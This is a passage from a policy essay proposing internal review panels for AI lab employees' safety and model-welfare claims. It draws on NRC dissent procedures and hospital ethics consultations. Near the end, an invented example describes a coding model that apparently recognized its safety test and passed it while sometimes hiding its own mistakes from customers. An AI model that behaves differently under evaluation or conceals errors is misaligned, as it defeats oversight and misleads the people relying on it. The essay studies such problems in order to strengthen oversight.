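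Company lawyers represent the company. They may in good faith advise a panel to write down as little as possible, because an opponent could use the panel's findings in court. If a lawyer directs the inquiry, the company may also be able to keep the results secret by claiming legal privilege. Hospital committees often include the hospital's own lawyers and risk managers, and Pope sees this as one reason the committees end up protecting the hospital. A lab panel should have its own lawyer. The company's lawyers can comment on a draft, but they should not decide what goes into the final version.

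### Who could watch the panel

The board of directors is an obvious candidate. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Unlike the alternatives, such a committee can act on a finding at once. But directors work part-time, depend on executives for most of their information and owe duties to the company. They would be much more useful if the panel reported to them directly and they could hire their own experts.

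Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company. The trust has some power over outside review of the company's safety work. It could reasonably use that power when a panel and the executives disagree, or when an employee has good reason to think the panel was not impartial. But the trust is not completely independent of investors, because a large enough majority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic disclosed when it set up the trust.

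Outside auditors are the newest option. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed with the White House to hire them by the end of the month. An auditor can check whether a lab followed its own procedure and can reread a sample of rejected claims, but will probably arrive too late to help with a claim about a launch that is days away. The lab also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed may be lenient.

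A panel shared between labs would come closest to Pope's remedy. It would suit welfare claims especially well, because few people have studied the subject and no single lab is likely to see enough cases to learn much. The Right to Warn signatories also wanted a route to an independent body, and a shared panel could be that body if the labs did not control its appointments.

Secrecy is a serious obstacle because the panel would need to see unreleased models, and perhaps working methods for defeating their safeguards. Employees of rival labs therefore could not sit on it. Full-time panel staff could, if they worked on the lab's premises and took nothing away. Accounting firms already handle the secrets of competing clients, though leaked accounts are less dangerous than a leaked model.

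The other obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. If representatives of four labs voted to delay a fifth lab's model, the vote could look like such an agreement. The labs would run less legal risk if the shared panel only reported its findings and each company decided alone how to respond. They could also describe the plan to the US Justice Department, which will say in advance whether it intends to challenge it.

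A lab could start with a direct line from the panel to the board, since that needs nobody else's cooperation. The board should then hire an outside reviewer for any disputed finding about a catastrophic danger. A shared panel is worth pursuing but would take much longer to set up.

### How a nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a procedure that is closer to what a lab needs than anything in a hospital. An employee who thinks the agency has taken the wrong position on a technical, legal or policy question can file a Differing Professional Opinion, even if nobody has broken a rule. The agency sends allegations of misconduct to its inspector general instead.

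The NRC (2023) describes the process in a management directive. The employee must normally try to settle the matter informally first. She then fills in a form explaining the agency's position, why she disagrees and what could happen if nothing changes. She rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. She can also list people she would like on the panel, in order of preference.

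A program manager aims to screen the form within ten business days and may bring the employee and the decision maker together to look for a quick solution. If that fails, the NRC sets up a panel for the case, usually with three members, including one from the employee's list. In one case, an employee complained that the agency was closing a long-running safety issue by checking compliance, without establishing that the danger was gone. The employee chose the panel's third member.

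The chair can't be the employee's boss or her boss's boss, and no panel member should have authority over her. As far as possible, the agency also excludes from the panel anyone who helped form the disputed position. The panel meets her, writes a short summary of her concerns and sends it to her to correct, which helps keep the panel from refuting a claim she never made. Her motives and qualifications should play no part in the review.

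The panel aims to report within 75 business days, and its report is not binding. The head of the office that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, which should take no more than another 30 business days and must include written reasons. A dissatisfied employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top staff official or, for some offices, to the commissioners, and can't appeal further. Whoever hears the appeal gets a written response from the first decision maker and can consult anyone, but doesn't have to appoint a new panel.

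Panels sometimes side with the employee. One case concerned an illegal shipment of radioactive waste from the Columbia Generating Station in Washington State. According to the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel "could not understand the rationale" for the agency's decision to accept part of the plant's own review, and found the employee's point substantiated.

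A lab should copy the practice of giving the employee a say in who sits on the panel. It costs nothing, and she will find it harder to dismiss an unfavorable report if someone she chose helped write it. One member of three can't control the result, but can make sure the others read the employee's evidence.

The lab should not copy the rule on who decides, because the head of an office has an interest in defending what that office published, even if someone else wrote it. The process is also far too slow for a lab. The agency's goals are 135 business days for a decision and 77 for an appeal, or about ten months in total, and the directive allows extensions. A lab could release several new models in that time. The process also doesn't cover positions that are still in draft. For those, staff use a related procedure called non-concurrence, in which they formally object to a document before a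 manager signs it. A claim about a planned launch is more like a non-concurrence, so a lab would need to accept claims both before and after the launch decision.

### What happened to the people who used it

The NRC has surveyed its staff about dissent for decades. Its Office of Enforcement collected the results in a study of reprisal, which the agency released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). In 1994, 25% of respondents thought the climate for filing a differing opinion was favorable and 40% thought it was not. Some employees described filing one as "suicidal to your career".

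The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up in general rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though it had not changed significantly since 2009. The formal procedures still worried people. In 2015, about 62% said they would be willing to use one and about 15% said they would not. Of those who would not, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all staff thought using the procedures hurt a person's career, and about half didn't know.

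It is harder to establish whether that fear was justified. In 2010 the agency's inspector general examined complaints from employees who had filed non-concurrences. Several had received lower performance ratings right afterwards, but the inspector general could not show that the filings were the reason. An engineer might have received a low rating for weak work, and a manager who wanted to punish dissent would be unlikely to record that motive.

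The agency also surveyed people who had filed formal objections, but it blacked out their answers in the study because the group was so small that readers might have identified individuals. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gave earlier figures, probably from people who had used the non-concurrence procedure. Three quarters of the participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting, and 63% felt excluded from work activities. A quarter said that supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

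These are the impressions of a small group of people, many of whom had presumably lost the argument. The study concluded that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Dave Lochbaum (2018) went further than the study in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, as the title shows. But a hesitant engineer is unlikely to care whether her colleagues' stories are statistically representative. The study treats the perception of reprisal as no less important than the reality, because the stories alone can keep people quiet.

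Another review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), collected more than 400 concerns about the procedures from staff, managers and outside organizations. People who had filed objections mainly doubted that the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases mainly complained about the time the reviews took. Harrison said the project's biggest challenge was to improve the agency's reviews while spending fewer hours on them.

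The review recommended keeping access as open as before but matching the effort to the importance of the issue. A repeat claim with no new evidence might not need a panel, and a simple claim might need only one reviewer. Harrison also wanted someone like an ombudsman to coach both sides and check afterwards how the process had treated them. NASA, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Pfizer all had one. At the FDA, a manager who rejected a recommendation had to write a memo explaining why. A lab should require the same of its executives and send the memo to the employee and the board.

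The NRC has since adopted several of these ideas, including the informal attempt at a quick solution and smaller panels. Congress also required it to submit a progress report on the reprisal study, *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations*. In September 2026, while the NRC was rewriting much of its rulebook, it was asked in a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) to hand over non-concurrences that its staff had filed. An NRC manager who overrules an engineer knows that a senator may later read the engineer's objection, which an executive at an AI lab has much less reason to expect.

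A lab can't rely on a promise not to retaliate if even a public agency with an inspector general has trouble convincing its staff that it won't. After an employee makes a claim, someone outside her management chain should compare her ratings, pay and assignments over the next year or two with those from before. Her manager should have to justify any sharp drop to that person before it takes effect. This would also protect a manager who has an honest reason for a low rating. It would not catch colleagues who stop inviting her to lunch or to the meetings where decisions are actually made.

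### Appeals at a lab

If the panel rules against an employee, or rules for her and the executives reject its advice, she should be able to appeal to the independent directors herself, without permission from the people she is appealing against. Contractors should have the same right, unlike at the NRC, where they can file an opinion but not appeal.

The directors can ask whether a panel member had a conflict of interest, whether the panel ignored evidence or skipped an available test, and whether the executives' reasons address the panel's finding. If something went wrong, they can order a new review by people who took no part in the first, including at least one from outside the company. The directors can't rerun the experiments, and they shouldn't second-guess every technical judgment. Managers should be able to appeal too, especially against a hold, because a mistaken hold can cost a great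 deal.

An appeal has to be quick to affect a launch. The lab could allow one week to file an appeal and two weeks to decide it, keeping any hold in place until the decision. Whether the launch should wait depends on whether a ruling for the employee would still be useful three weeks later. The launch can usually go ahead during the appeal if the risk is minor or the lab can fix it after release.

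When employees lose an appeal about a hidden risk but still think they are right, the lab should tell them in writing which outside authorities they can lawfully contact. Employees with model welfare claims have no such authority to contact, so the outside reviewer may be the only person they reach who doesn't work for the company. They should therefore have a say in choosing that reviewer.

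## Written records and measured results

Directors who hear an appeal and outside reviewers who read the case a year later have to rely on the panel's written record. Hospitals have worked out fairly well what this record should contain, though they disagree about who should see it. They know much less about whether their ethics consultations help.

### What an ethics note contains

An ethics note is the written account of a consultation. Childers, Marron and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical ethics consultation documentation in the era of open notes*, combined three published methods into a list of eight elements. Suppose an 80-year-old woman refuses to have an infected foot amputated. Her surgeon thinks she will die without the operation, and her son wants the hospital to go ahead anyway. Using the list from Childers and colleagues, a consultant would do roughly the following:

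1. Record the facts: her illness, her chances with and without surgery, and her circumstances at home. Add what she, her son and the staff value, and any law or hospital policy that applies.
2. Check that the problem is an ethical one. Whether antibiotics could still save the foot is a question for the surgeon.
3. Name the principles at stake, here mainly her right to decide for herself and the doctors' duty to act for her good.
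4. Decide whether to gather more information. Perhaps nobody has checked that she understands she could die.
5. Briefly summarize the case and the ethical issues in it.
6. Propose a plan, and justify it by weighing the principles, her rights, the likely consequences, similar past cases and professional standards.
7. Check that the conclusion is consistent with the rest of the note.
8. Make a recommendation, for example that the surgeon should not operate if she understands what refusing means.

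The sixth element is the most useful to a later reader, who can't check a recommendation without its reasons. The VA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* has a space for the options the consultants considered and why each was or wasn't justifiable. Consultants who did not read the patient's chart or visit the patient must explain why. If a field is irrelevant, they write "Not Applicable" so readers know they considered it.

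A long form can discourage people from filling it in. VA ethics consultants had to complete 26 fields for each case in a national database, and some avoided documenting their cases, according to *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation* (Kusterbeck, 2025). The VA cut the form to six fields: a description of the case, the ethical concern, the question, the analysis, the recommendations and the plan. Consultants then documented more cases and finished each record an average of 4.5 days sooner. They may have had more cases to document, but more of them also said that they now documented every case.

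### Patients who read their notes

Most ethics consultation services keep two records, according to *Sharing Ethics Consultation Notes With Patients Through Online Portals* (Mangino and Danis, 2020). In one common model, consultants put the details in the service's own files and a short analysis with recommendations in the patient's health record. Patients have a legal right to see their health record, but not the service's files.

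Few patients used their right to see their records when they had to request a copy. Since April 2021, the 21st Century Cures Act has required hospitals to give patients free online access to most clinical notes as soon as they are written. If an ethics consultant writes that a patient's son may be thinking about his inheritance, the son could read the note on his phone before the consultant has left the ward.

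One advantage of open notes is that patients can find errors in them. Childers and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which one in five patients who read a note about an outpatient visit found a mistake, and 40% of those who found one considered it serious. An ethics note based on a faulty chart will repeat its errors unless someone who knows the patient can correct them. Tim Lahey, who directs clinical ethics at the University of Vermont Medical Center, argues in *Patients, Families Viewing Ethics Consult Notes in Real Time* that if the discussions have been open, "there should be no surprises in our notes".

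Some notes could still do harm. *An Open Discussion of the Impact of OpenNotes on Clinical Ethics* (2022) lists six kinds of reasons for leaving information out, including emotional harm to the family, damage to relationships and unfair bias in the reader. A patient who could read a note about whether to tell her something would also learn it from the note.

To get around this, some hospital ethics services hide all their notes from patients, although Childers and colleagues are not sure the law allows it. Mangino and Danis would sometimes write a full note for the clinicians and a summary for the patient. They don't consider a clinician's discomfort enough reason to withhold a note, but they also don't want openness to discourage staff from asking for help. Childers and colleagues worry that patients who discover a second record will lose trust, and suggest that consultants sometimes leave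 a matter out of the record. That spares people's feelings, but nobody can later review what the consultant left out.

Hospitals also have some legal reasons for secrecy. Doctors assess one another's work in peer review, and nearly every US state keeps those records out of malpractice suits. Some states give ethics committees similar protection. The theory is that people will criticize a colleague honestly only if a jury will never hear the criticism. That is plausible, but the protection also means that a family who sues may never learn how the committee reached its decision.

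### What a lab should write down

A lab panel needs a record that is short enough for people to complete and full enough for a stranger to check. Seven entries would probably do:

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Claim | The employee's own words and the date, followed by the panel's summary once she has corrected it |
| Evidence seen | The logs, tests and interviews the panel used, and the exact version of the model |
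| Evidence refused | What the panel asked for and did not get, who refused, and why |
| Findings | A finding on each statement in the claim, with reasons and each member's confidence |
| Dissent | Any minority view, in the words of the people who hold it |
| Action | What the panel advised, what the executives decided and why, and who must do what by when |
| Review date | When someone will check that the action happened, and what would reopen the case sooner |

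The panel needs the employee's own words because a paraphrase can change the claim. "The model behaves differently when it thinks we're watching" might become "concerns about test coverage", which a manager could resolve by adding more tests of the same kind.

In its written record, a lab is most likely to leave out any mention of evidence its staff refused to provide. The security team may have a good reason to withhold some logs, but a finding of "not supported" is weaker if the panel never saw the logs most likely to support the claim. An employee who appeals should be able to find out which logs the panel didn't see, without having to guess which logs exist.

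The panel also has to preserve the evidence. Labs replace models every few months and delete old logs, and nobody can repeat a test on a model that no longer exists. The lab should keep the tested version of the model, the transcripts and the test code at least until the appeal deadline and the review date have passed. If the panel later finds a mistake in its record, it should add a dated correction and leave the original text in place.

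### Secrets and lawyers

A lab's records may contain details that would be dangerous as well as embarrassing to disclose. A finding might reveal how to defeat the safeguards of a model that millions of people use, or a weakness that would let a thief copy an unreleased one. The panel can put such details in a restricted annex and give the employee and the board a version that omits them but includes the findings, reasons and dissent.

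This is a form of double record, so the objection from Childers and colleagues applies. The lab can answer most of that objection by stating in the shorter version that an annex exists, what kind of material it contains and who has read it. The two versions must also reach the same conclusion. The employee should see anything in the annex that she already had access to when she made her claim, since hiding it from her would protect nothing.

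Legal privilege is harder to deal with. A US company can usually keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this privilege to what employees had told company lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a lab can't hide a failed safety test by telling a lawyer about it, though it may be able to hide a report that explains what the failure meant and who knew.

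A lab that sent every claim through its lawyers would also have a reason to keep the reports from regulators and outside reviewers, because a company usually loses legal privilege over a document by sharing it with outsiders.

The lawyers' concern is reasonable. Suppose a lab releases a model that two panel members thought unsafe, and the model then injures someone. The victim's lawyers will want to read that dissent to a jury. To avoid this, a cautious panel might write only "concerns discussed and addressed" and settle everything else by phone. The lab would then have little evidence to defend itself with, even if it had good reasons for the release, and the next panel would have nothing to learn from.

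The panel should write its record as a routine business document, and the company's lawyers should put their legal advice in a separate memo, which can stay privileged. People who sue the lab may then obtain the panel's record, a serious legal risk that some executives will think too great. Legislators could reduce it by protecting what panel members say to one another, as states do for peer review, while letting courts see the evidence, the findings and the executives' response.

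### What hospitals know about their results

The survey of access to ethics services by Fox and colleagues is also the best source on how much US hospitals use and evaluate those services. The researchers sampled 600 general hospitals, oversampling large ones because they handle most of the cases, and weighted the results to represent the whole country. Of the sampled hospitals still open, 462 (77.1%) took part.

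US hospitals carry out an estimated 68,000 case consultations a year, 94% more than in 2000. The median hospital handles three a year, no more than it did in 2000, but the median for hospitals with at least 400 beds has more than doubled, so the growth was mostly in large hospitals.

The Greenwall Foundation, which paid for the survey, reports in *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021) that consultants now record their cases in patients' charts more often and in more detail than in 2000. Hospitals therefore have better material for judging their consultations, but the share that formally evaluated their ethics service fell from 28.0% to 19.1% over the same period.

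A hospital with three cases a year couldn't learn much from statistics. A lab may also have too few cases at first, and would do better to have someone read each one closely.

### A trial in intensive care

Lawrence Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known trial of ethics consultation in JAMA in 2003. At seven US hospitals, nurses identified patients in adult intensive care units whose treatment involved a conflict over values. The researchers randomly assigned 278 patients to an ethics consultation and 273 to usual care. A consultant or a small team began work within 24 hours of the request.

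The main results concern the patients who died before they could leave the hospital. Nanavaty, in *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, gives these averages:

| Days, among patients who died in the hospital | Consultation | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| In the hospital | 8.66 | 11.62 |
| In intensive care | 6.42 | 7.86 |
| On a ventilator | 6.52 | 8.22 |
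| On artificial nutrition and hydration | 7.36 | 8.38 |

The trial reported the first three differences as statistically significant. *Ethical case interventions for adult patients* (Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues, 2019), a review for the medical evidence organization Cochrane, recalculated the trial's margins of error. By its figures, chance could more easily explain the differences in intensive care and ventilator days, and the difference in hospital days was only just significant.

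About 63% of the patients in the consultation group died, compared with 58% in the usual care group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among people who took part in a consultation, 87% of the patients and relatives who answered and 92% of the doctors and nurses found it helpful. About 70% of the relatives agreed with the decision, compared with 81% of the staff. More than a quarter of the relatives and more than a quarter of the staff found the process stressful.

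Schneiderman's group interpreted the shorter stays as a reduction in "nonbeneficial" treatment, meaning treatment that failed to get the patient out of the hospital alive. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if the consultants had pressed families to give up too early. If a family agrees to turn off the ventilator on day five, the patient counts as a short stay in either case. Telling the two apart would require comparing each decision with what the patient wanted.

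Another problem is that the table covers only the patients who died, although the researchers randomized all 551. If a consultation affects who dies in the hospital, the two groups of dead patients may differ in other ways too, so comparing them loses some of the protection that randomization gives.

Other trials are inconclusive. Schildmann and colleagues found four randomized trials with 1,165 patients in total and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. One of the others, with 384 patients, sent an ethicist to everyone who had been in intensive care for five days, whether or not there was a conflict. It found no reduction in time in the hospital or on a ventilator. A small trial in Taiwan found more agreement about patients' care after consultations, but agreement doesn't mean the decisions were good.

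### Choosing what to measure

*Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 48 studies to see what researchers had measured. Thirty-one studies measured some form of quality, most often whether people found the consultation useful. Twenty-three measured aspects of the process, such as whether it produced a consensus, and 19 measured clinical matters, such as changes in treatment. Eight measured personal effects like stress or confidence, and five measured costs or length of stay.

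Few of these studies used a validated questionnaire, and different researchers used the same word for different things. Very few asked patients or families for their views. Two studies measured moral distress, roughly the strain of being unable to do what one thinks is right, and both asked only health care staff.

Bell and colleagues also explain why days in intensive care are a poor measure of a consultation's success. Suppose a dying patient wants to stay on a ventilator until her grandchild is born. Her doctors may regard the extra days as wasted, but a good consultation might well conclude that she should have them, and a researcher counting days would then record the consultation as a failure.

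Staff satisfaction is no better as a measure. In the trial with 384 patients, 86% of staff were satisfied with the care when an ethicist was involved, compared with 81% otherwise. Among patients and their representatives, 75% were satisfied with an ethicist and 84% without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Schildmann and colleagues suggest that a service run by a hospital may lean toward pleasing its staff. A lab should expect the same problem, since a panel could satisfy launch teams by never delaying a launch, or employees by always agreeing with them.

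Another approach is to judge the reasoning. *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool* (Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues, 2016) presents a way for raters to score a consultation from its written record, based on the ethics question, the information about the case, the analysis and the conclusions. *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) describes a plan to score 300 such records from hospitals around the country. A lab could hire outside experts to score a sample of its panel's records, with the final finding removed so that they judge the reasoning before they know the result.

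This would catch a panel that ignored an obvious option or drew a conclusion its evidence didn't support, but not a well-argued finding that rests on a false fact. For claims about hidden risks, the lab can sometimes check the panel's findings against later events. Suppose the panel has rejected 40 claims, giving each a 5% chance of being true. About two should turn out to be true. If six do, the panel has probably been too dismissive, because six or more would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time if its estimates were right and the claims were unrelated. Most labs would need several years to accumulate 40 such cases, so they should score the panel's shorter-term forecasts in the meantime.

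Later events can't settle welfare claims, so the lab can check only whether the reasoning was sound, whether a second team would reach the same finding, and whether anyone carried out the precautions the executives accepted.

A lab should also survey employees who have never made a claim, as the San Diego hospitals did. *Assessing ethical competence and ethical climate* describes a newer questionnaire for health care staff, whose topics include how freely colleagues can discuss ethical concerns. A lab could adapt it and compare the answers of junior and senior staff. The results would show whether people trust the procedure enough to use it, but not whether its findings are correct.

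### What labs could publish

AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* sorts companies by how much they reveal about their whistleblowing systems. A company at Level 0 says only that it has a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, including how it investigates reports, how long that takes and how to appeal. Level 2 requires evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and the share of anonymous reports.

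AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, and put none at Level 2. On its page, AIWI credits only OpenAI with a public policy and does not yet count Anthropic's. The ratings measure openness, not quality, so a lab could reach Level 2 by publishing figures even if they showed its system working badly.

Some companies already publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports. Labs covered by California's law must already report to their directors every quarter, so they should have much of the data.

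A lab could publish the number of claims each year, with separate counts for alleged rule breaches, disputed risks and model welfare. It could also report how many claims it rejected at intake, and the median and longest times to a finding. Outsiders would also want to know how many claims the panel supported, how often executives rejected its advice, and how many findings were reversed on appeal. The most revealing figures might be the number of retaliation complaints and the share of claimants who left within a year, compared with the company's usual rate.

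A low number of claims is not necessarily good news, though readers could easily take it that way. AIWI cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, in which companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study shows only an association, but it is a good reason not to treat a low count as a success. Targets would make matters worse, because if a lab promised to close 90% of its cases within 30 days, its panel would be tempted to avoid slow experiments, which are often the only way to settle a claim about a model's behavior.

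Small numbers can also identify people. If a lab reports that its one welfare claim was "not supported" and that the claimant has left, everyone on her old team will know who she is. The NRC blacked out part of its own study for this reason. Leaving out the small figure may not be enough. If the lab publishes a total of 14 claims and says 12 were about risk or rule breaches, anyone can work out that two were about welfare.

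The US agency that runs Medicare deals with this by withholding any count from 1 to 10, and any other figure that would let a reader calculate it. A lab with 14 claims a year could publish little more than the total under that rule. It could publish the total every year and a breakdown of the combined figures every three years, when the numbers are larger. Several labs could also have an outside body publish their combined figures, although this would hide one lab's bad record. The board and the outside auditor should get the complete figures in any case.

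Retaliation complaints need separate treatment, because a company could use a privacy rule that lets it report "fewer than 11" to conceal a problem. The auditor could read every complaint and publish a statement on whether someone independent of the managers involved had investigated each one, and whether the lab had corrected any retaliation the investigators found. The auditor could do this without revealing how many complaints there were or who had made them.

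## A complete procedure tried on two example claims

The following procedure is a proposal that combines hospitals' intake rules, the NRC's panels and some of what OpenAI and Anthropic already do. Nobody has tested the combination. The two example claims and all the figures in them are invented.

Other people have proposed parts of such a procedure. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that any US government project to build AGI give staff a dissent channel that resolves technical disputes rather than just passing them on to management. A three-person panel would be the model, and a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, suggest that a company's ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though they warn that this could easily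 make things worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators working inside labs take a serious concern to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government.

Anthropic already has some of this, but not a panel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the company 75% on whether it has an executive risk officer and 10% on whether it has a committee that advises management on risk. The second score is low because Anthropic asks for feedback but has no standing committee.

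### Stages and time limits

The urgent time limits apply when a launch or another hard-to-reverse step is less than a month away. All limits are in working days.

| Stage | Who acts | Urgent / ordinary limit | Document | If it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Intake officer and two readers from outside the team concerned | 1 / 5 | Receipt, then a decision with reasons | The claim goes to the panel |
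| Interim hold | Intake officer for 3 days, panel chair for up to 10 more, then independent directors | Same day | Notice of what must stop, why and until when | The employee can call the chair directly |
| Panel selection | Chair, who takes one of three members from the employee's list | 1 / 5 | Members' names and financial interests | The directors choose |
| Fact-finding | The team of three | 5 / 15 | List of evidence seen and refused | The team reports what it has and what is missing |
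| Hearing | The team, the employee and the manager responsible | 1 / 5 | Draft finding and both responses | Either side can respond in writing |
| Written finding | The panel | 2 / 5 | Finding on each statement, with any dissent | Members send separate opinions to the board |
| Management's reply | An executive who did not make the disputed decision | 2 / 10 | Memo accepting or rejecting each recommendation | The directors decide |
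| Appeal | Independent directors | 2 for a hold; otherwise 5 to file and 10 to decide | Decision with reasons | Any hold stays in place |
| Publication | The board | Once a year | Number of claims and their outcomes | The outside auditor reports the missed date |

At every stage, employees keep any legal right they have to go to a regulator, Congress or another outside authority. They don't have to tell the lab first or wait for the panel. Under a similar NRC rule, using the agency's dissent procedure doesn't affect an employee's right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress. The lab should state its own rule in the receipt, so that the employee knows it from the first day.

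An urgent claim should get a finding within ten working days and a reply from management two days later. An ordinary claim could take 35 days for the finding and another ten for the reply. That is within the limit of about three months for feedback in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which also requires an acknowledgment within seven days.

The NRC now works much faster than its 2023 directive required. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency has cut its goal for a Differing Professional Opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences, which concern drafts, historically took 59 days and now have a goal of 11 to 15. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days, which suggests that two weeks is feasible, though two cases can't show whether the faster reviews are as thorough. Much of the time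 saved comes from letting reviewers work on nothing else until they finish, and a lab should do the same. A lab should also copy the NRC's practice of giving employees working time to prepare their case, since people who have to do it late at night during a busy week will probably write a worse one.

Hastings-Woodhouse would go further on holds by letting any member of the technical staff stop a training run at once through a single contact. The longer the pause lasted, the more senior the approval it would need. She cites as a precedent the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. She acknowledges that a saboteur could misuse this power. In the proposed procedure, the contact is the intake officer on call, who can refuse a request. This gives some protection against sabotage, but the officer might make the wrong decision.

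OpenAI and Anthropic could do all of this with their existing powers. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) confirms that its board committee can delay a release, and Anthropic says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate.

### A claim that training causes distress

A researcher reports that a new training method is making a model show distress. The method gives the model hard tasks, has a second model criticize each attempt, and rewards improvement. In the logs, the model often calls itself worthless and sometimes begs to stop. The training run has ten weeks left, and the researcher asks the lab to abandon the method.

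The intake officer finds no broken rule and sends the claim to the panel. If the model can suffer, every week of training may add to the harm, so the officer looks for something the lab could easily stop in the meantime. Halting the whole run would waste a great deal of computing time, but the training lead agrees to leave out the tasks that produce the most distress until the panel reports, since he can put them back later. The change takes an engineer one afternoon. Because the training lead agreed to it, the officer doesn't need to impose a hold.

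The researcher chooses a specialist in models' internal activity for the team. The chair adds an engineer who understands the method but did not work on this run, and an outside member who studies animal welfare. The lab's welfare officer will argue on the model's behalf, and the training lead will explain what the lab would lose by changing the method.

The team could train one copy of a model with the criticism and another without it, but this would deliberately reproduce what the researcher wants to stop. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) suggests reducing such risks by using simpler systems or refining the experiment, so the team uses a small model and only as many runs as it needs for a clear answer.

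The team can't solve the problem just by making the criticism gentler. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that in pilot tests, overly mild criticism had no distinguishable effect, while extreme language could make the model stop taking part. The researchers considered removing the unpleasant conditions or canceling the study, but went ahead because they thought the results might protect many future systems. They also noted that no standard exists for how unpleasant such an experiment should be allowed to be.

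Three people can't read thousands of transcripts, so the team has AI models from several developers count the distressed passages and checks a sample by hand. Using several developers' models reduces the risk that a model's bias toward its own family will skew the count. *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, a proposal by a public health physician, would use a similar mix of models to review safety tests for welfare concerns.

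The small model expresses distress in 12% of transcripts with the method and 1% without it. When the team removes tasks that have no solution, the 12% falls to 4%. Impossible tasks therefore account for nearly three quarters of the increase, and the criticism itself accounts for much less than the researcher thought.

The team then looks for the kinds of evidence listed in Eleos AI's *Research priorities for AI welfare*: a model's self-reports, its choices and measurements of its internal activity. The model reports distress. When it can leave a task, it leaves impossible tasks far more often than other tasks. Its internal activity resembles its activity when it writes about people in despair. The team cannot tell from any of this evidence whether the model is suffering or has learned to imitate suffering.

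The panel's finding is "supported" for the claim that the method makes the model express distress, mostly through impossible tasks, and "cannot be settled now" for whether the model suffers. The panel recommends permanently removing the impossible tasks and letting the model end a task when it is stuck. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that Anthropic has already introduced a "bail button" for distressed behavior. Both changes would cost a few thousand dollars, which fits the advice in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* to adjust training in proportion to the probability and severity of the harm.

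Abandoning the method would cost about $1 million. The safety team also opposes abandoning it, because the criticism teaches the model to admit its mistakes. Two of the three investigators think these reasons are enough to keep the method for now. The third wants the lab to switch methods and writes a dissent.

The training lead has a reason to accept the easy changes even if he thinks the welfare claim is absurd. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that if models have states resembling distress, those states will affect their behavior, whatever the models' moral status. The paper also describes a possible conflict between safety and welfare, since many safety tests work by deceiving the model about its situation. A panel would find a claim against one of those tests much harder to resolve.

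The responsible executive accepts both changes and declines to abandon the method. The researcher receives a letter:

> You were right that the method makes the model express distress. Most of it came from tasks with no solution, which we have permanently removed. The model can also now end a task when it is stuck. We do not know whether the model suffers, and we know of no test that could determine this. We will keep using the method because replacing it would cost about $1 million and might make the model worse at admitting mistakes. One panel member disagreed, and her reasons are attached. The panel will review this decision in six months, or before we use the method on another model if that is sooner. It will also review the decision earlier if there is better evidence that models' reports of distress reflect their internal states. You have five working days to appeal. We know of no public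 authority that takes complaints on a model's behalf, but you are still free to contact a public authority or see a lawyer.

She may well be disappointed, because she asked the lab to stop and it didn't. She could also reasonably suspect that the panel will write "cannot be settled now" every six months forever. The lab should have to report at each review what research it has done on the question since the last one, to make that harder. If it has done none, the panel should say so in its finding. Even with good research, the question may stay open for many years.

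### A claim that a model recognized its safety test

On a Monday, eight days before a launch, an engineer reports a problem with a coding model's safety test. The test measures how often the model hides its own mistakes from a customer. The model did so in 2 of 1,000 runs, well under the lab's limit of 1%. But she has found remarks in the logs suggesting that the model had detected that it was being tested, and she thinks it passed only for that reason.

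The intake officer acknowledges the claim the same day, tells the launch lead, and orders the testing team to keep the logs and the exact version of the model. The officer doesn't need to hold the launch yet because it is far enough away. By Tuesday evening, two readers have sent the claim to the panel and the chair has chosen a team.

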